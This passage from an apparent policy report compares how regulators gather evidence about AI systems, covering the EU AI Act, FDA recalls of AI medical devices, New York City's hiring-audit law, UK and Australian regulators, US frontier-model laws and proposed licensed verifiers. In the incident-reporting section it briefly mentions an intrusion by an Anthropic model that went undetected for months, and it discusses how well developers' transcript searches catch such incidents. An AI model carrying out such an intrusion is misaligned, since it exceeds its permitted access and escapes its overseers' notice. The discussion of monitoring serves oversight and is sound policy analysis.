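No harmonised standards exist for these models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any. The European Parliament notes that the Commission instead points developers to its voluntary code of practice, which contains the reporting templates described earlier. Following the code gives a developer a practical way to show compliance, but not the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would give.

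The AI Office also supervises most products that a developer builds on its own model. National authorities supervise products that a different company builds on the model, such as the bank's loan system. An investigator handling a complaint about that system may find that the AI Office in Brussels has the test results for the underlying model, while a national regulator has the record of what the bank did with it.

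### AI medical devices and early recalls

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized AI medical devices for years, so researchers can compare the evidence available at authorization with what happened later. Most of these devices enter the market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and usually doesn't have to run a new clinical trial.

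In *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (2024), Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues looked for published evidence on 521 FDA-authorised AI devices. They found no published clinical validation for 226 (43%). Only 22 had been through a randomised trial. Some makers may have given the FDA data that they never published, so these figures cover only the evidence that a doctor or hospital can check.

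In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Branden Lee and colleagues found that 60 of the 950 devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024 had been recalled, 182 times in total. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most affected products without reported clinical validation.

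This fits the idea that inadequate testing lets faults reach patients, but other explanations are possible. If most AI devices lack clinical validation, most recalled ones will lack it too, even if validation makes no difference. Comparing the recall rates of validated and unvalidated devices of the same kind, age and sales volume would better show whether validation matters.

Such differences could matter a lot when comparing types of company. Publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. That is at least eight times as many recalls per device as other companies had. They may have rushed products out to please investors. They may also sell far more units, which gives faults more chances to appear. Or they may have better systems for finding and reporting faults, since a company that never looks for errors will have few recalls.

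The share of early recalls is also high partly because the FDA authorised many of these devices recently, and a device that has been on sale for ten months can't yet have had a recall in its third year. The 182 recalls involved 60 devices, about three per device, so a few products with many recalls could have a large effect on the results.

The studies show why the FDA's records are useful. Each authorised device and each recall has a public entry, so outsiders can link a product's authorisation to its later failures. The evidence used for authorisation is the weak point, because similarity to an older device gives the regulator little information about how new software will read scans at a hospital with different equipment. The studies can't show, however, how many recalls a clinical trial would have prevented.

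### Checking compliance with New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use some automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tools in advance.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Its main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. In discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign.

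For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13. They may have missed some that were hard to find, but audits that are hard to find won't help many job applicants.

These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly. Each employer decides whether its tool is covered and does not have to publish that decision. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a tool at all, may use one that the law does not cover, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because neither the public nor the regulator can tell the three cases apart.

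Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, or employers may be leaving bad results unpublished. An employer with a bad result has a reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law doesn't cover it, and in either case may never publish the result.

*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, examined how New York City enforces its law on hiring tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mostly on complaints and received two in two years. When auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters went to the wrong place. Even with a working helpline, few applicants would have complained, because they usually learn about a tool from the employer's notice, and non-compliant employers don't give one.

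The department had also looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The auditors couldn't confirm these cases because they too lacked proof of which tools the law covered. Still, the difference suggests that the department needed better reviewers at least as much as more documents. Low fines are a weaker explanation. Fines can reach $1,500 for each day of use, or nearly $550,000 a year, but hardly any employer had reason to expect one.

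Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva consider the New York law too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much (*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026). A wider definition would help, but employers would still decide privately whether it applied to them. The EU AI Act deals with this better. If a provider thinks its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the Act's high-risk list, it must write down why and register the system. Authorities can ask for the written reasons. The July amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. A New York inspector with a similar register could start by checking the employers who had claimed an exemption.

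### Using existing powers in the UK and Australia

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so regulators apply existing laws. DRCF's *AI Assurance* (2025) describes how four of them treat assurance evidence.

The most relevant regulators for the bank are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The FCA holds firms responsible for fair outcomes whatever technology they use. A bank can commission assurance to help it comply, but it is still responsible if customers suffer. The CMA's examples of likely breaches of consumer law include AI that quotes inaccurate prices. The law applies even if another company built the system, so the bank could not simply blame its supplier for a wrong overdraft fee. The CMA can demand a firm's data and code, and penalties can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

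Ofcom, the communications regulator, encourages online services to use outside assessments when they judge the risk of illegal content. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, looks for external audits and has sometimes asked companies under investigation to commission one. It has also run voluntary audits of companies that develop or supply recruitment AI, and found considerable room for improvement. Companies that volunteer are probably not the worst ones, but the ICO examined how they worked, which gave it much better evidence than New York's inspectors could get from employers' websites.

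Australia considered a law closer to the EU's. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing, record-keeping and conformity assessment. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws instead.

### Incident reports and logs

Once a system is in use, a regulator depends on companies to notice and report problems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and send summaries of their assessments of risk from using models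 internally to the emergency services office.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois enacted a law with the same limit in July 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws as a national standard in practice because the large developers operate in all three states (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

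A short reporting deadline is useful only if the developer looks for incidents. Anthropic did not find a January 2026 intrusion by one of its models until August, and a 15-day limit that starts at discovery would not have made the report any earlier. Besides the incidents themselves, regulators could ask developers to report how many transcripts they searched and how many planted incidents the search found. Regulators could then distinguish a developer that found nothing after a thorough search from one that hardly searched.

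To investigate a failure, a regulator also needs records from the time it happened. Under the EU AI Act, companies must keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. If the bank's loan system wrongly rejects an applicant in January and she complains in September, the log of her application may have been deleted, though the technical documentation will still exist. The bank would be wise to keep logs for as long as customers can bring a complaint.

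### Licensed verifiers in the United States

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits as well as reports. Large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). This duty starts in January 2028, and developers must publish redacted versions of the audit reports. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

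Two proposals in Congress go further and would license the auditors, which they call independent verification organisations.

| Law or bill | Status | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | Annual audit from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Licensed verifier reports every six months |
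| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee since July 2026 | Annual audit, and a licensed verifier for the largest developers |

The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. A federal centre would license verifiers that could show they were independent of the AI industry and had a sound plan for testing. Each large developer would hire a verifier and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier would have to report any limit on its access. If it learned that an earlier finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to tell the centre. This short deadline suits evidence about these models, which goes out of date quickly.

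Under this draft, a verifier would check whether a developer follows its own rules and judge whether the developer keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. The second task is much harder, because two honest verifiers could agree on the chance that a model helps someone make a weapon and still disagree about the value of the medicines it might help discover. The verifier's report should therefore state the risk and the benefit separately.

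The draft applies some lessons from the Gujarat experiment, in which pollution auditors became more honest once someone other than the firms they audited paid them and checked their work. The centre could order another audit to reproduce a verifier's findings. But each developer would still choose its own verifier, and verifiers would compete for clients. Under the draft, a verifier would lose its licence if models it approved turned out to be too risky. That threat is weak if catastrophes are rare, because a careless verifier could go years without approving a model that causes one.

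The centre would publish only summaries of the combined findings, and the draft exempts the verifiers' reports from freedom of information requests. The provisions would expire after three years. Since the first audit isn't due until the end of the first year, there would be time for about five audits.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned this part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) says that developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over three years would need an annual compliance audit and would have to publish a redacted report of it. Developers with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending above $10 billion would also need a licensed verifier, which would have to tell the government within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce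 could then suspend the model for 45 days under a provisional order and 90 days under a final one.

The emergency power would let the government act on what a verifier finds. The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but this rule is weaker because the summary mentions only a power to raise that threshold. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing, the government would need the power to lower it.

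LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as still in committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. If it passed, it would stop states from imposing their own audit, transparency and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk, and Illinois's audits might never begin. The earlier draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group as saying that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

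### The unpublished White House framework

A US executive order of 2 June 2026 also called for a framework under which developers may give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before public release. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that officials had shown a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but did not plan to publish it. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026).

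Developers have reason to take part even though it is voluntary. In June the government used export controls to take Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market until the company strengthened their security. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as licensing in practice.

The administration has not clearly explained the secrecy. Forlini suggests national security and a wish to avoid comments from outside researchers as possible reasons. Some secrecy would be sensible, to keep test questions out of training data and to protect trade secrets. Publishing how testers got a model to help with a cyberattack would also help attackers, and developers may share more information if they trust the government to keep it confidential.

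These reasons justify withholding the questions and some of the results, but not the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, made this distinction in a letter to the president in September. They accept that the government may withhold some parts of the framework but want it to publish the standards, requirements and structure. They warn that a document known only to the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and let the large ones shape the rules. Congress also needs to see the framework if it is to write a law on the same subject.

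When a government keeps its evidence about a model secret, almost no one else can use it. If a bank learns that the government reviewed its supplier's new model, it can't tell whether officials spent a month attacking the model or an afternoon reading the developer's own report, or what would have counted as a failure. The government could publish the risks it tests for, the criteria for a pass, the version and date, and whether it asked for changes, while keeping the test questions and successful attacks secret. Driving tests work in much the same way, with public rules and a route that learners don't know in advance.

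### A shield for companies or a barrier to small ones

The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that badly designed assessment could protect AI companies more than people. A company might meet a narrow requirement and then use the certificate to answer every complaint. In New York, an employer can publish an audit with a good impact ratio for women while its tool rejects disabled applicants, because the required audit doesn't cover disability.

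The draft Great American AI Act would directly shield licensed verifiers, but not developers, from some lawsuits. People could not sue a verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct. If a verifier knowingly ignored a fault that led to $1 billion of property damage but no injuries, it would owe the victims nothing. It could lose its licence, and the victims could still sue the developer.

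This immunity is much broader than the protection Brundage and colleagues suggest, which would cover only auditors who follow established good practice. A verifier that can't lose money through carelessness has less reason to be careful, and no insurer has a reason to check its work. Trahan's office lists no immunity for verifiers in its summary of the FRONTIER Act.

Fathom, an organisation that supports the newer bill, defends licensed verifiers by arguing that testing methods change too fast to be written into law. It wants verifiers to compete to improve their methods, while meeting one public standard and taking responsibility for real-world results. Competition might well produce better tests if the developers buying them wanted the most demanding ones, but developers may prefer the quickest. The government would therefore have to repeat some of the verifiers' work and publish how each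 verifier did.

Whether a company can use required evidence to avoid responsibility also depends on what a pass means in law. The FCA holds a firm responsible whatever assurance it bought, so the bank can't easily use that assurance as a defence. Under the EU AI Act, an authority can act against a system that meets every requirement if it still poses a risk. The FDA's authorisation of a device doesn't prevent a recall. In each case the company has to keep good records, which an investigator can use against it.

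The objection about small firms is mostly about fixed costs. If a developer needs two outside audits a year at $1 million each, the total is 0.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 40% for one with $5 million. The American proposals avoid this by exempting smaller developers. The EU can't rely on size in the same way, because a hiring tool from a ten-person company can treat applicants just as unfairly as one from a large company.

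*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU's July amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems without removing their excessive demands. This is somewhat too harsh, since the EU also extended a simplified form of quality management from the very smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones. But the postponement itself removes none of the work. If the missing standards are still unavailable in late 2027, a small firm will face the same duties with no agreed way to meet them, while a large one can pay lawyers to work out its own.

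Requiring evidence can also help small firms. When buyers can't tell good products from poor ones, large, well-known suppliers suffer least, so a mandatory test helps unknown suppliers most, provided they can afford it. Regulators can keep the price down by publishing free test methods and templates, and by asking small suppliers for the raw counts from one well-designed test before asking for a full management system.
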